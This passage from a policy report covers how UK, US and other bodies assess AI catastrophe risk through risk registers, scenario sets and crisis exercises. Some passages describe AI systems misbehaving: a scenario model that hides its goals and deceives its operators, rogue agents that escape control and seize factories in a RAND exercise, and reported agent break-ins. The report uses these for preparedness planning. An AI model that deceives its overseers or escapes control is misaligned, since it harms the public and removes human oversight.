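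The 2023 register extended the time horizon to five years for accidents and natural hazards but kept it at two years for attacks. The 2025 and 2026 editions use the same periods. ICPEM, a professional body for emergency managers, objected that many threats to the UK develop over longer periods. The *Chronic Risks Analysis* has since partly filled that gap.

It is unclear whether the floor of 1 in 100,000 still applies. Neither the method published with the 2025 register nor the 2026 guide mentions it, and their lowest likelihood band is anything below 0.2%. More changes may follow, because the government is reviewing its method. It will start applying the lessons of that review in 2027, according to *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan* (2026), a progress report from the Cabinet Office.

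The older document gives several other reasons for leaving out a risk, even one above the floor: its impact was too small to challenge central government, a more likely risk had similar effects, its description was too specific, or there was too little evidence to assess it. Officials could have left out an AI catastrophe for lack of evidence without thinking it especially unlikely.

### Comparing the floor with the Delphi study

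The highest figure in the Delphi study by Saeri and colleagues was a 21.5% chance that dangerous AI capabilities would cause catastrophic harm within five years. If the chance is the same each year, the yearly figure *p* satisfies

(1 − p)^5 = 1 − 0.215

which gives about 4.7%. That is roughly 4,700 times the old floor. On the register's matrix, the five-year figure would score 4 for likelihood, the same as a pandemic.

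The 4.7% estimate and the register's floor measure different things, so the gap between them does not show that the government has ignored a risk thousands of times above its own limit. The floor is a condition for entering the assessment, not an estimate of the danger from AI. The 4.7% comes from experts' beliefs about a broad category of harm, in which a $100 billion loss counted as a catastrophe. Each entry in the register must be a specific event, with evidence that it could happen. Any specific event within the broad category would have a lower probability than the category as a whole.

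The gap still makes low probability a poor explanation for the omission. The panel's estimates would have to be thousands of times too high for the whole category to fall below the floor. The superforecasters put the chance of human extinction from AI this century at only 0.38%, but spread evenly over 78 years, that is still about 0.005% a year, or five times the floor. They may have thought most of the danger lay late in the century, which would make next year's risk lower. But neither group gave answers that would make an AI catastrophe too unlikely to consider.

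A fairer test would start with a scenario like those in the register. Officials might describe an AI system that spreads outside anyone's control and disables hospital computers across England for a week. They could then ask a panel how likely that event is within five years, and compare the estimate with those for other risks in the register. The estimate would still be a judgement, but everyone on the panel would be judging the same event.

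### The influenza lesson

Even a high place on the register does not guarantee the right preparations. Before COVID-19, pandemic influenza was among the most serious risks on the UK's list. In the 2017 edition's worst case, half the population would fall ill and up to 750,000 people would die. A separate entry on emerging infectious diseases, including new coronaviruses, gave an estimate of several thousand people ill and up to 100 deaths. COVID-19 was an emerging infectious disease, but the harm it caused was much closer in scale to the influenza scenario.

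The UK government explains in the 2025 register that planners had expected influenza plans to overlap considerably with plans for other diseases that spread easily through the air. They were partly right, since hospitals need extra beds and staff in either case. But the antiviral drugs the UK had stockpiled for influenza were of little use against a coronavirus. The country's influenza strategy also assumed that stopping the spread of a new virus would be impossible, so officials had done little to prepare for mass testing, contact tracing or a lockdown.

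The Inquiry's first report, in July 2024, found that the UK had prepared for the wrong pandemic. It recommended that the government consider a wider range of scenarios for each risk instead of relying on a single worst case. It also recommended more attention to preventing and limiting a disaster, as well as to dealing with its consequences.

The Cabinet Office says pandemic planning now includes all five routes by which a disease can spread, and that its review of the method is considering multiple scenarios for each risk. The 2026 register includes "disease X", a pandemic caused by an unknown pathogen, and gives it a 5% to 25% chance of occurring within five years.

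Officials could repeat the influenza mistake with AI. Suppose they added one AI scenario to the register, in which a company's model attacks the electricity grid. Departments might buy generators and practise contacting the company so that it could shut the model down. Neither would help much if the real emergency was an open-weight model corrupting bank records, because no company could shut it down and the power would still be on. Two or three contrasting scenarios would make such gaps easier to notice, though each one takes staff time to write and update.

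### Testing the response

The government also prepares for consequences that many risks share, such as mass casualties or the loss of essential services, which gives it some protection when a scenario turns out to be wrong. In 2026 it tested these preparations in a National Capabilities Assessment, an internal review of whether it could cope with the worst cases used for planning. The review covered 23 state capabilities, meaning specific things a government can do in a crisis.

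The Cabinet Office's progress report does not list the 23. They might include topics covered by a separate assessment of local emergency planning, such as evacuation and shelter, excess deaths, cyberattacks and disruption to water supplies.

For the first time, a dedicated team "red-teamed" the national assessment, or looked for weaknesses in it, with support from the Government Office for Science. This was useful because a department that judges its own readiness has a reason to rate itself too highly. The Cabinet Office says it is now acting on the "systemic findings" but does not say what they were, so outsiders cannot tell which capabilities were weak.

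Many of these capabilities would be useful in an AI emergency. People who have lost their water supply need bottled water whether a criminal, a rogue AI agent or a burst pipe cut it off. But an assessment based on the worst cases for other risks may miss capabilities that are rarely needed outside an AI emergency. For example, a minister might need to find out quickly which data centres were running a dangerous model and have it switched off in all of them.

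### The American assessment

In the United States, Congress passed the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act in 2022 as part of its annual defence legislation. The Act requires the Department of Homeland Security to report on events serious enough to significantly harm or set back human civilisation worldwide. The Act doesn't define this threshold numerically, but it is much higher than the thousand deaths required for a top score in the UK.

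The report must include expert estimates of the risk over the next 30 years and list possible threats, even very unlikely ones. Officials using the older British method would have excluded many of those threats because they were below the minimum likelihood or the evidence was too thin.

RAND's *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024) covers six dangers: AI, nuclear war, severe pandemics, rapid climate change, supervolcanoes, and asteroid and comet impacts. Willis and colleagues concluded that the overall risk had grown in recent years and would probably keep growing over the next decade.

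The assessment gives no frequency for an AI catastrophe. It treats AI partly as something that could worsen other dangers, such as pandemics and nuclear war. It also considers whether AI could destabilise governments, economies and infrastructure, or leave people unable to control their own future.

This approach puts AI next to nuclear war without first requiring a reliable probability, but it gives an official with a limited budget less help in choosing between the two. The British matrix makes such comparisons easier, though only for risks that officials can score.

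The Act also requires the department to follow the report with a strategy for keeping people safe and meeting their basic needs after a catastrophe. The department has to add this strategy to federal emergency plans and then test it in a national exercise. RAND's assessment describes the dangers and recommends more research and planning, but the department still has to write the strategy.

The Act requires a new report only every ten years. That interval is short enough for supervolcanoes but too long for AI. An AI model first took over AISI's simulated company network eighteen months after RAND published its assessment.

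## How are scenarios of AI's future built?

Officials can write down a few very different futures for AI and check their plans against each one, because they cannot score every possible development in a risk register. The Government Office for Science has published two sets of these scenarios and described its method in enough detail for others to copy or criticise it.

### From 32 futures to five

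More than 70 experts from universities, companies and government contributed to the first set of scenarios, the Government Office for Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2024). They worked quickly because the office wanted to use the results at the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023.

The team began with 27 open questions about AI's future, such as whether computing power would run short and how the public would feel about the technology. It grouped these under five critical uncertainties, which are factors that strongly affect the outcome but that nobody can yet settle. The five are how capable AI systems become, who controls and can use them, how safe they are, how widely people use them, and how well countries cooperate. The team treated other developments as nearly certain. For instance, it expected frontier models to keep improving for at least a few years, so every scenario includes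 some improvement.

For each of five critical uncertainties, the team described two extreme but plausible outcomes for 2030. These outcomes combine into 2^5 = 32 possible futures, far too many to plan for. To reduce the number, the team used morphological analysis, in which analysts list the possible outcomes for each factor and remove combinations that could not plausibly occur together.

They do this by checking outcomes in pairs. One pair was high capability and open access. High capability meant an early form of AGI that could improve itself and act without human input. Open access meant more start-ups and open-source developers, and models that needed less money and computing power. The two could plausibly occur together, although they seem to conflict because the most capable models have usually been the most expensive to train. A cheaper training method could bring such a model within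 reach of a small company. They evidently kept this pair, because in one of the final scenarios developers release highly capable but unpredictable open-source models. Rejecting it would have removed the 8 of 32 futures that contained both outcomes.

Five uncertainties with two outcomes each give 40 pairs of outcomes to check. After the checks, 13 futures remained, and experts voted to help choose five. The aim was to pick diverse and interesting futures rather than the most likely ones, so being chosen is weak evidence that a scenario is probable.

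### The 2026 edition

GO-Science updated the scenarios in June 2026 with AISI and the science department. It made small changes to the five uncertainties and added a sixth by separating job losses from adoption, since a company can use AI heavily without laying anyone off. Each scenario has a score from 1 to 5 on each uncertainty. The ends of the scale are the lowest and highest levels that GO-Science finds plausible for 2030, so even a 1 for capability means systems substantially better than those of 2026.

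| Scenario | Capability | Distribution and access | Security | Adoption | Labour displacement | Global cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

Six scales with five points each allow 5^6 = 15,625 combinations. GO-Science revised earlier scenarios to produce four of its five, instead of starting again from all these combinations. It added the fifth, Augmented Growth, to give a better balance of risks and opportunities.

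The scenarios Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy have the same capability score, and AI can do most of the work of a remote employee in both. In Augmented Growth, companies mostly use AI to produce more, and the economy booms. People stay in charge of most tasks, partly because computing power is scarce. In Transformation Economy, companies replace large numbers of staff, two American firms supply most users, and UK unemployment rises to recession levels. A finance ministry that planned only around how capable AI becomes would miss this difference.

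### Slow Burn and Take-Off

The widest gap in AI capability is between the Slow Burn and Take-Off scenarios. In Slow Burn, progress slows after 2028, limited by computing power, current model designs and data about specialised work. AI writes nearly all software but still struggles with open-ended tasks. In Take-Off, AI systems automate AI research, and from 2029 the best of them outperform experts at nearly every cognitive task.

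The distribution scores are close, at 3 and 2, but the two scenarios are very different for the UK. In Slow Burn, a market crash in 2028 bankrupts many start-ups. The surviving companies compete on price, and open-weight models come closer to the best closed ones. In Take-Off, the leading American companies merge into a partnership with their government. The US government gets each new system first, its closest allies get limited access several months later, and the public waits several months more.

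For security, Slow Burn scores 4. AI agents sometimes delete files or fall under an attacker's control, but defenders also use AI and generally keep up. Take-Off scores 1 because the leading system developed hidden goals during training and deceives its operators, who have already given it control of critical systems.

Slow Burn scores 1 for both adoption and labour displacement, and Take-Off scores 4 for adoption and 5 for displacement. In Slow Burn, legal worries and public opposition hold companies back from adopting AI, and most of the lost jobs are junior ones. In Take-Off, only half of the workers AI replaces find new jobs, while investment and spending by the wealthy keep the economy growing fast.

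Cooperation scores 3 in Slow Burn, where countries compete over AI but avoid serious escalation. It scores 1 in Take-Off, where the arms race is as tense as the Cold War and a small lead in AI could leave a rival defenceless against cyberattack.

### One policy in two futures

GO-Science recommends stress-testing a policy by examining where it would work or fail in each scenario and what would make it hold up better. For example, British ministers could stress-test a policy of relying on AI companies to test their own models voluntarily.

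In Slow Burn, this policy mostly works. Serious failures are rare because companies give AI systems little autonomy and defenders keep pace with attackers. The main weakness is funding, since companies have cut spending on safety research since the crash and tests that earn nothing are easy to drop. Ministers could correct this fairly cheaply, for example by paying AISI to repeat a sample of the tests.

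In Take-Off, the policy fails, and it would fail even if Parliament made the tests compulsory. The leading system hides its goals, and when something goes wrong, the fault looks isolated and the repair seems to work. Its developers dismiss warnings because they fear losing the race. British testers get access only after the US government has been using the system for months, so even a test that exposed the problem could come too late.

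In this comparison, making voluntary testing compulsory helps mainly in Slow Burn, where the danger is smaller. Ministers worried about Take-Off would do better to seek an agreement on early access while American companies still make their own decisions. They could also limit how much control AI systems get over power grids and payments. Those limits would prevent some accidents in Slow Burn too.

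GO-Science mentions a similar failure in its advice on preparing for shocks, in which governments and leading companies agree on checks for new models, but the checks don't work because nobody can test a general-purpose system for every use.

### No likelihoods and no British policy

GO-Science deliberately gives no likelihoods for its scenarios. It argues that more data or better calculations cannot resolve this kind of uncertainty, although it used forecasts and trends to help describe what AI might be able to do by 2030. Leaving out likelihoods stops planning meetings from turning into arguments about odds, but people start arguing about them again when they have to decide what to fund.

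Suppose manual controls for the power grid cost £50 million, prevent £1 billion of damage in Take-Off and are useless in the other four scenarios. They are worth buying if the chance of Take-Off is above 5%. Officials without an estimate of that chance may treat all five scenarios as equally likely, which gives Take-Off 20% and justifies the purchase. Or they may dismiss Take-Off as science fiction and buy nothing.

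The scenarios also leave out any new policy by the UK government, an approach the first edition calls "policy off". Officials can't fairly test a new rule against a future in which ministers have already introduced one. But the Government Office for Science concedes that it is implausible for the government to do nothing before 2030. The scenarios are therefore bleaker than futures in which ministers respond. In Transformation Economy, for example, unemployment rises sharply and tax revenue falls, but the government introduces no new measures to help.

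Leaving policy out of a scenario completely is also difficult. In the Augmented Growth scenario, the EU and the Five Eyes countries have agreed shared safety standards for the most capable AI systems. The UK is one of the Five Eyes, so an official who used this scenario to test whether the UK should join such an agreement would be assuming that it already had.

When the Department of Health and Social Care adapted the scenarios, it used only Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off, because it assumed that AI would become advanced and wanted to know how the health system would use it. This saved work but left out the futures in which AI falls short of expectations. A hospital that has stopped training junior staff because it expects AI to replace them would be worst off in Slow Burn, especially if its AI supplier went bankrupt in the crash.

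### Other ways to build scenarios

The AI Futures Project, a small American forecasting group, released *AI 2027* in April 2025. It is a single detailed story in which a fictional company called OpenBrain uses AI to speed up its own research until its systems far surpass people. The story then splits into two endings. In one, the race with China continues and AI wipes out humanity; in the other, the company slows down and people keep control. *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy*, also by the AI Futures Project, calls *AI 2027* a "descriptive forecast", so readers can fairly ask how accurate it has been.

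The authors later judged that events in 2025 had moved at about 65% of the scenario's pace. If that ratio held, an event set two years after publication would happen about three years and one month after publication. The ratio may not hold, because progress in the scenario speeds up as AI takes over more of the research. The authors have also revised their forecasts since publication.

Nobody could grade GO-Science's scenarios this way, because GO-Science expects the future to combine parts of several of them. A single scenario with dates can be shown to be wrong, which makes it useful for learning. It is riskier for planning, because a policy that suits one sequence of events may fail in another.

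Cass-Beggs and da Mota, in *AI National Security Scenarios*, describe a more selective approach. CIGI and Canada's Privy Council Office, which supports the prime minister and cabinet, held a one-day workshop in Ottawa in March 2025. About 30 people took part, including intelligence officials, AI researchers and industry representatives. The organisers combined five rates of AI progress, two levels of human control and three numbers of leading developers (many, two or one), which gives 5 × 2 × 3 = 30 futures. They chose five of these for 2030:

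- AI Stall, in which AI barely improves
- Precarious Precipice, in which AI is very capable but still short of AGI
- Hypercompetition, in which two or more rivals each control a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people
- Hyperpower, in which one actor controls the only superintelligence
- Rogue ASI, in which nobody controls it

The organisers preferred extreme futures because they thought governments neglected them. They doubted that people could control a superintelligence, but included two scenarios where people succeed, since some companies and governments hope for that outcome. Control does not remove the danger in either scenario. In Hypercompetition, two powers could stumble into a catastrophic war, and in Hyperpower, one power could rule everyone else.

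Three of the five scenarios involve superintelligence, but the organisers never claimed that it had a 60% chance of arriving by 2030. An official would get that figure by treating the set as a sample of likely futures. The organisers did argue that even a 5% chance of AGI or superintelligence within five years would make it irresponsible for governments not to prepare.

The Centre for Future Generations used morphological analysis on a larger scale. It listed 25 factors, kept nine that were fairly independent of one another, and framed each as a yes-or-no question, such as whether AI can make AI research at least three times faster. The nine questions allow 512 combinations of answers but only 144 pairs, so checking pairs is much less work. Rejecting a single pair removes 128 combinations. The team grouped the remaining combinations into about ten storylines and asked 20 experts from outside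 industry to comment. It had assumed that an AI arms race would lead to war, but reviewers argued that the race might settle into a long standoff, so the team wrote both endings.

### Scenario scrutiny

In a stress test, officials take a future that someone else has written and ask whether a policy would still work in it. The AI Futures Project recommends a method it calls scenario scrutiny, which starts from the policy and involves trying to write a plausible story in which it makes the world better. The group thinks that many proposals for dealing with AGI fail scenario scrutiny, and that people can use the difficulties they have in writing the story to improve their proposals. It planned to apply the method to its own advice by writing a scenario of how the US government should act, along with a "policy playbook".

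Voluntary testing is a good policy to examine with this method. The story might begin in 2029, when a company's testers discover that its newest model has been hiding its goals. They tell the chief executive, who delays the release. A week later a rival launches a similar model, and the company starts to lose customers. The writer has to explain why the company keeps waiting. The rival could agree to wait too, but only if someone had arranged for companies to stop together. The policy includes no such arrangement, and a minister who read only a summary of it might miss the gap.

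A scenario may also depend on someone acting strangely. A reader of the AI Futures Project blog suggested that an author could still defend a plan that requires a US president to behave irrationally by giving reasons to expect that behaviour.

Scenario scrutiny is better at finding faults in a policy than at proving that it will work. A good writer can make a weak policy succeed on paper, and one scenario in which it succeeds shows only that success is possible. The test would be harder if the policy's supporters wrote its first steps and a sceptic wrote how companies and other governments respond.

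### Three objections

Vivid stories can seem more likely than they are. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked professional forecasters about a break in diplomatic relations between the United States and the Soviet Union. Some forecasters considered the break alone, and others considered a Soviet invasion of Poland together with a break. The second group gave the higher probability, although two events together can't be more likely than either one alone. Long AI scenarios can lead readers to the same mistake. If a story has ten steps, and each has an 80% chance of following from the one before, the whole story has about an 11% chance of coming true.

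Supporters reply that the stories are meant to help people imagine unfamiliar conditions. OECD OPSI, an observatory of public-sector innovation, counts stories among the main strengths of scenarios. It says one exercise was valuable because it tested how people would act in a world they had neither expected nor chosen. GO-Science also states repeatedly that its scenarios are not predictions, and presenting five of them makes it harder to mistake any one for a forecast.

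Considering several scenarios can also mislead people. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), the psychologist Philip Tetlock reported that experts who worked through many possible futures tended to raise their probabilities for too many of them, until the total exceeded 100%. A workshop organiser could guard against this by asking participants for their estimates before and after they read the scenarios, and making the answers add up to 100%.

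Readers also cannot see from a small set how its scenarios were chosen. The 2026 edition has no scenario in which very capable AI is also widely available. Only Open Frontier scores above 3 for distribution, and its capability score is 1. The first edition had a scenario with highly capable open-source models, but GO-Science merged it into Take-Off, where the notable developers have stopped releasing open-weight models. GO-Science reasons that very capable systems would need so much data and computing power that large companies would control access to them. That is plausible, but in July 2026 AISI found the best open-weight models only four to seven months behind closed ones on cyber tasks. An official who uses only the 2026 set will not test a plan against a publicly downloadable model as capable as the one in Take-Off.

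Consistency checks can hide assumptions as well. The Centre for Future Generations removed futures in which one developer was at least a year ahead of all others, the leading American developer was less than a year ahead of its leading Chinese rival, and there was no international safety agreement. The first two conditions contradict each other if the leading developer is American, but both are true if a Chinese company is two years ahead. The check therefore also removed futures in which a Chinese company has a clear lead and there is no agreement.

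The centre at least published this check, so readers can dispute it. It also says it left out futures in which powerful open-weight models are not misused on a large scale, because it thought them less useful to policymakers, not because they were unlikely. CIGI printed its full grid of 30 futures, and GO-Science explains how each uncertainty affects the others, which helps departments build their own scenarios.

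Comparing several sets of scenarios is a good way to find futures that one set has missed, but agreement between sets is weak evidence that they are right, because some of the same people contributed to more than one. Cass-Beggs, da Mota and two of the people behind *AI 2027* gave the Centre for Future Generations feedback on its scenarios. Two of the Centre's other advisers also advised GO-Science.

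Scenarios about AI also go out of date quickly. The first edition warned that parts of it might, and GO-Science published it in April 2025, more than a year after finishing it. The 2026 edition replaced the "AI Disappoints" scenario with "Slow Burn", because AI no longer seemed likely to disappoint conclusively. It also cut the safety score of the scenario that became "Take-Off" from 4 to 1.

GO-Science tries to make its new scenarios last by describing what AI can do and how it affects people in 2030, without following individual models. Some of them may still be too cautious about how fast AI will progress. In the two scenarios where progress simply continues, AI completes tasks that would take an experienced person a month or longer. METR's longest measured time horizon in February 2026 was 12 hours, and GO-Science cites a doubling time of seven months. At that rate, the horizon would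 reach a working month, about 167 hours, by the middle of 2028. This suggests that officials should not treat the two scenarios as the fastest plausible progress, though it doesn't show that the scenarios are wrong, because METR's tasks are tidier than most real work and GO-Science says it didn't simply extend one trend.

Events have also overtaken the mildest scenario, Slow Burn, whose examples of misbehaving agents in 2030 include deleting emails and documents. Within five weeks of publication, Hugging Face announced the break-in by OpenAI's agents. An attack on another company is more serious than those examples. A department could review the scenarios after any such event instead of waiting three years for a new edition.

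### Do scenarios improve decisions?

GO-Science reports that departments across government have used its first set of scenarios and that demand for them is regular. This shows that officials find the scenarios useful, but not that the scenarios improve their decisions.

Some experimental evidence suggests that scenarios might improve decisions. Philip Meissner and Torsten Wulf reported in *Cognitive Benefits of Scenario Planning* (2013) that a full scenario exercise made management students less likely to change their decision because of how the choice was worded. That is an improvement, but the students were working on a business case and did not face the elections, budgets and other departments that government officials do.

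The effect of scenarios on government planning is hard to measure because only one future happens. A department may prepare well for a crisis that never comes, or make a poor plan and be lucky. Researchers could still learn something by randomly choosing which policy teams use the scenarios before finishing their plans. Reviewers who did not know which teams had used them could then check each plan for a response in case companies' tests failed or a foreign supplier cut off access, and researchers could compare the two groups. After a few years, they could also check which plans departments had to rewrite in a hurry.

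## What do crisis exercises with officials show?

Unlike reading a scenario, a table-top exercise requires officials to make decisions. They play decision-makers in a simulated crisis and have to agree on a response before time runs out. They quickly find out whether they know who is in charge, what the law allows and whom to call.

### How an exercise runs

RAND's exercises on AGI take two hours and involve ten to sixteen people, who don't have to prepare. In the sessions that Smith and colleagues describe, each person plays a member of the Principals Committee of the US National Security Council, the cabinet-level group that advises the president in a crisis. A facilitator plays the national security adviser and chairs the meeting.

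An expert briefs the group on a crisis set 12 to 18 months in the future. Participants can ask questions, but the intelligence is incomplete. They discuss options that their fictional staffs have drawn up, then recommend a course of action to the president. In the second turn the facts change, usually for the worse, and the group decides again. The facilitator then asks participants what they now think of their first decision. Note-takers record the discussion, and analysts compare the notes from several sessions.

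A group can easily adopt a plan without noticing that it depends on one assumption. The second turn is useful because the group will notice this if the assumption fails an hour later.

RAND calls this format "The Day After". *"The Day After..." Study* (Millot, Molander and Wilson, 1993) used it to examine nuclear proliferation for the US Air Force. Teams had to work out what to do after someone used nuclear weapons against the United States, an ally or a neutral country. In 1995 RAND adapted the format to cyberattacks for the Defense Department, in sessions with more than 170 participants. *Strategic Information Warfare* (Molander, Riddile and Wilson, 1996) describes three steps. Participants start on "the day of" a crisis, move to "the day after" a major event in it, and then return to "the day before" to discuss what the government could do now to avert it. Only some of the AGI sessions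 include this last step, although that step is the most likely to produce a policy proposal.

### The three European exercises

RAND Europe, AISI and Mila also used two turns in their exercises in Germany, the Netherlands and France, which they reported on in July 2026. About 45 to 60 senior officials took part in total.

In the first turn, when criminals were using only FlowGPT, ministers had some leverage because the government had publicly backed and funded the company that built it. They could make further funding or public contracts conditional on the company sharing information or restricting access to the model. But Shamir and colleagues report that acting against the company meant admitting a failure of oversight and damaging a national asset.

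In the second turn, a competitor released an equally capable open-weight model with few safeguards. Even if ministers had persuaded FlowGPT's developer to block suspicious accounts in the first turn, criminals could now download the rival model and run it on their own computers, where no company could block them. Further limits on FlowGPT would mostly affect its lawful users, including people defending networks. Ministers could still protect hospitals and power companies or warn organisations at risk, because neither measure depended on the developer.

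The officials' national agencies also had no baseline assessment of how exposed critical infrastructure was to AI-enabled attacks, so a minister with one spare team of cyber specialists could not tell whether to send it to the hospitals or the water companies. Officials found specific, practical advice to the most exposed organisations more useful than a broad public warning or silence.

The officials lacked a crisis threshold and an independent way to judge the model. They also needed help from other countries, but international negotiations were too slow for the crisis. One question was whether to share intelligence about the attacks only with a few trusted allies or more widely, even with potential adversaries. Sharing widely would help more victims repair their systems, but it could also show attackers what the defenders knew.

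### RAND's American exercises

RAND ran its Robot Insurgency exercise four times over two months, starting in spring 2025. Smith and colleagues list who attended:

| Session | Current or former principals | Current or former government staff | Senior analysts | Junior analysts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 10 | 2 | 14 |
| 2 | 3 | 0 | 6 | 4 | 13 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 9 | 12 |
| 4 | 3 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 11 |

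Analysts from RAND and other organisations made up 33 of the 50 participants. Only the fourth session consisted entirely of current and former officials, and the third included just one official. The preferences that the report attributes to participants in all four sessions therefore reflect the views of policy researchers more than those of officials.

In the first turn, a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems has killed 26 people in Los Angeles. Similar attacks are happening worldwide, and nobody knows who is responsible. A week later, the group learns that AI agents outside anyone's control carried out the attack. The agents are spreading through the world's computer systems and have begun taking over factories. They do not communicate, and nobody knows their goals.

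In every session, participants first argued about who was responsible for the attack. They thought that an attack by China would be an act of war and would call for a military response, for example to stop China from moving against Taiwan. If a rogue AI was responsible, the United States would need China's help to lock down networks. Because a president could hardly do both at once, participants looked for measures that made sense whoever the attacker was, such as strengthening military communications and isolating data centres that the attacker might have infected.

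All four groups wanted to be able to shut down particular machines and systems, but doubted that the government could do it. They also wanted a channel, set up in advance, for discussing a rogue AI with China. In the second turn, they wanted to counterattack the agents but did not know how. Their ideas ranged from cutting off one data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which disable electronics over a wide area.

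Two groups discussed what to tell the public, and neither reached agreement. Some participants thought civilians might have to destroy dangerous machines themselves. Others feared that people would wreck equipment the country would need for its recovery.

In *Infinite Potential*, Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025) report on six sessions of a different scenario, Two Moonshots. In the first turn, US intelligence learns that China plans to spend $200 billion to achieve AGI within twelve months. In the second, a leading American company says it has reached what it considers AGI and asks the government for support.

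Participants wanted the government to be able to check both claims, but they disagreed about what to do if the claims were true. Those most worried about falling behind China wanted to speed up American AI or slow down China's. Those more worried about safety were willing to give up some of the American lead to reach an understanding with China. The disagreement depended partly on how much time people thought they had, which depended on what they meant by AGI.

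In RAND's largest series, Viral Uplift, participants faced an accidental pandemic while states and other groups raced to acquire similar AI-designed viruses as weapons. Shenk and colleagues report that participants gave the highest priority to better disease surveillance and early warning. The participants disagreed about whether AI had fundamentally changed the biological threat or only worsened existing threats, and about whether governments should restrict AI models or concentrate on the people likely to misuse them.

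The participants' first choice would be useful even if those disagreements were never settled, because a health ministry also needs early warning of natural outbreaks.

### Intelligence Rising

RAND's exercises give participants a crisis to respond to, while players of Intelligence Rising, a role-playing game about the future of AI, help to create theirs. Teams in the game run rival governments and AI companies, decide what to develop and negotiate with one another over several simulated years.

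The game Intelligence Rising grew out of an earlier role-play, which its designers had run at 30 events by the time they described it in *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (2019). They wanted to identify important decisions and research gaps, and to teach participants about AI policy. Facilitators ran 43 games of Intelligence Rising between September 2020 and July 2024.

Races between teams repeatedly made the simulated world less stable. Players often negotiated international agreements on AI but had trouble making them hold. Cybersecurity mattered a great deal because a team could lose its lead if someone stole its model. Unexpected crises sometimes changed the course of a game completely.

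An independent party drew these lessons from the three lead facilitators through structured questioning. This is more reliable than casual recollection, but the facilitators were still assessing their own game. They also help decide what happens when players act, so if they believe racing is dangerous, teams that race will probably run into more disasters. Policymakers can learn from the game how people negotiate when they distrust each other, but they have less reason to trust its finding that races end badly.

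### What an exercise can establish

A single exercise can reveal a gap in a government's preparedness, however unlikely the scenario. For example, it may show that twenty senior officials cannot say who has the power to order a data centre to disconnect.

If officials in an exercise appear to lack a legal power, the power may not exist, or it may exist in a law that nobody in the room knew about. A lawyer can find out which in a few days, and the remedy is either new legislation or a better briefing. The European finding about independent evaluation needs a similar check. France set up INESIA, a national institute for evaluating AI, in 2025. If French officials still felt dependent on the developer, the institute may have been too small to help, or the officials may not have known what it could do.

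An exercise can't show how likely a crisis is, because its designers decide that the crisis will happen. AI agents escaped human control in all four Robot Insurgency sessions because the scenario required it. More sessions would give better evidence only about how people respond.

Designers can also build a finding into the scenario. Smith and colleagues did not tell participants who the attacker was, and then reported that participants badly wanted to know. A report on other cyber exercises, on the website The Republic of Agora (2025), similarly describes how doubts about the attacker's identity made responses slower and more tentative. Both sets of designers were right to include this uncertainty, since Hugging Face also did not know at first who had broken into its systems. But it is more useful to learn how participants would have responded to each possible attacker, because the designers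 had not decided that for them.

Participants can also agree on a measure that would fail in practice. In RAND's 1995 exercises, most participants thought drastic steps such as shutting down an entire infrastructure would be an ineffective defence, and some doubted that a shutdown was possible. In 2025, all four groups wanted to shut down selected systems. None of these participants had to carry out a shutdown. An electricity company could learn more about whether one would work by disconnecting part of its own network for an hour when demand is low.

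### Who shapes the result

RAND was unusually open about how it chose the scenario for its 1995 exercises. The designers considered crises in the Persian Gulf, Taiwan, Russia and Mexico. They chose a Gulf crisis in which Iran threatens Saudi Arabia, partly because senior participants would find it familiar and believable. They also thought a conflict with China would tempt participants to discuss American cyberattacks, but their client wanted advice on defence.

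Molander and colleagues acknowledge that they deliberately concentrated severe threats into a short period. They observed that participants almost always became more worried about cyberattacks as the exercise went on. Participants may have learned something true about a neglected danger, but two hours of imaginary disasters would probably make most people more worried, whether or not the danger was real. To separate the two explanations, researchers could ask participants to estimate the probability of a serious cyberattack before the exercise and again several months later.

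Robot Insurgency emphasises loss of control because its designers thought the potential harm was so large, although they considered it unclear how it might happen. That is reasonable for one exercise, but a government that held no others would prepare its officials for a rogue AI and not for other risks, such as a leader who uses AI to stay in power.

The choice of second turn can also affect what officials conclude. In the European exercises, an open-weight rival made the government's influence over FlowGPT's developer nearly useless. If the second turn had shown that the developer could trace the criminals, the same officials might have left convinced that influence over companies was the best protection available.

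Small groups can also miss important problems. Participants in only one Robot Insurgency session pointed out that the rogue agents would probably have compromised the telephone and internet systems that the government needed to coordinate its response. If each group has a one-in-four chance of noticing such a problem, one group will miss it 75% of the time, and four groups will all miss it about 32% of the time (0.75^4). This supports RAND's short format, since a two-hour exercise is easy to repeat. But similar participants are likely to miss the same things, so it also helps to invite different people, such as telecoms engineers.

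The facilitator decides whom to call on and when to change the subject, and a confident former minister may persuade a room of junior analysts to agree. The published findings also depend on what the organisers thought important. RAND's note-takers recorded both the capabilities participants asked for and those the discussion implied they needed. An analyst who already wants the government to build a rapid-response team may take an ambiguous remark as evidence that it needs one.

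For most points raised, Smith and colleagues do report the number of sessions in which each came up, so readers can tell a common concern from an isolated one. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law's *Examining Critical Infrastructure Cybersecurity and Resilience*, a report on another cyber exercise, identifies questions that the exercise was not designed to answer. Organisers could go further by asking each participant to write down a recommendation privately before the discussion, then publishing how many participants made each recommendation, including the recommendations that the group rejected.

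### Do governments act on the lessons?

The British experience before COVID-19 is discouraging. In February 2016, health officials held Exercise Alice, which simulated an outbreak of MERS, a coronavirus disease. It raised questions about quarantine, contact tracing and protective equipment. Eight months later, about 950 people took part in Exercise Cygnus, which simulated an influenza pandemic. The organisers concluded that the country's plans were inadequate for a severe one.

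The UK Covid-19 Inquiry heard that by June 2020 the government had completed only eight of the 22 recommendations from Exercise Cygnus. One reason was that officials had switched to preparing for Britain to leave the European Union without a deal. The exercises had identified weaknesses, but ministers and departments gave other work priority.

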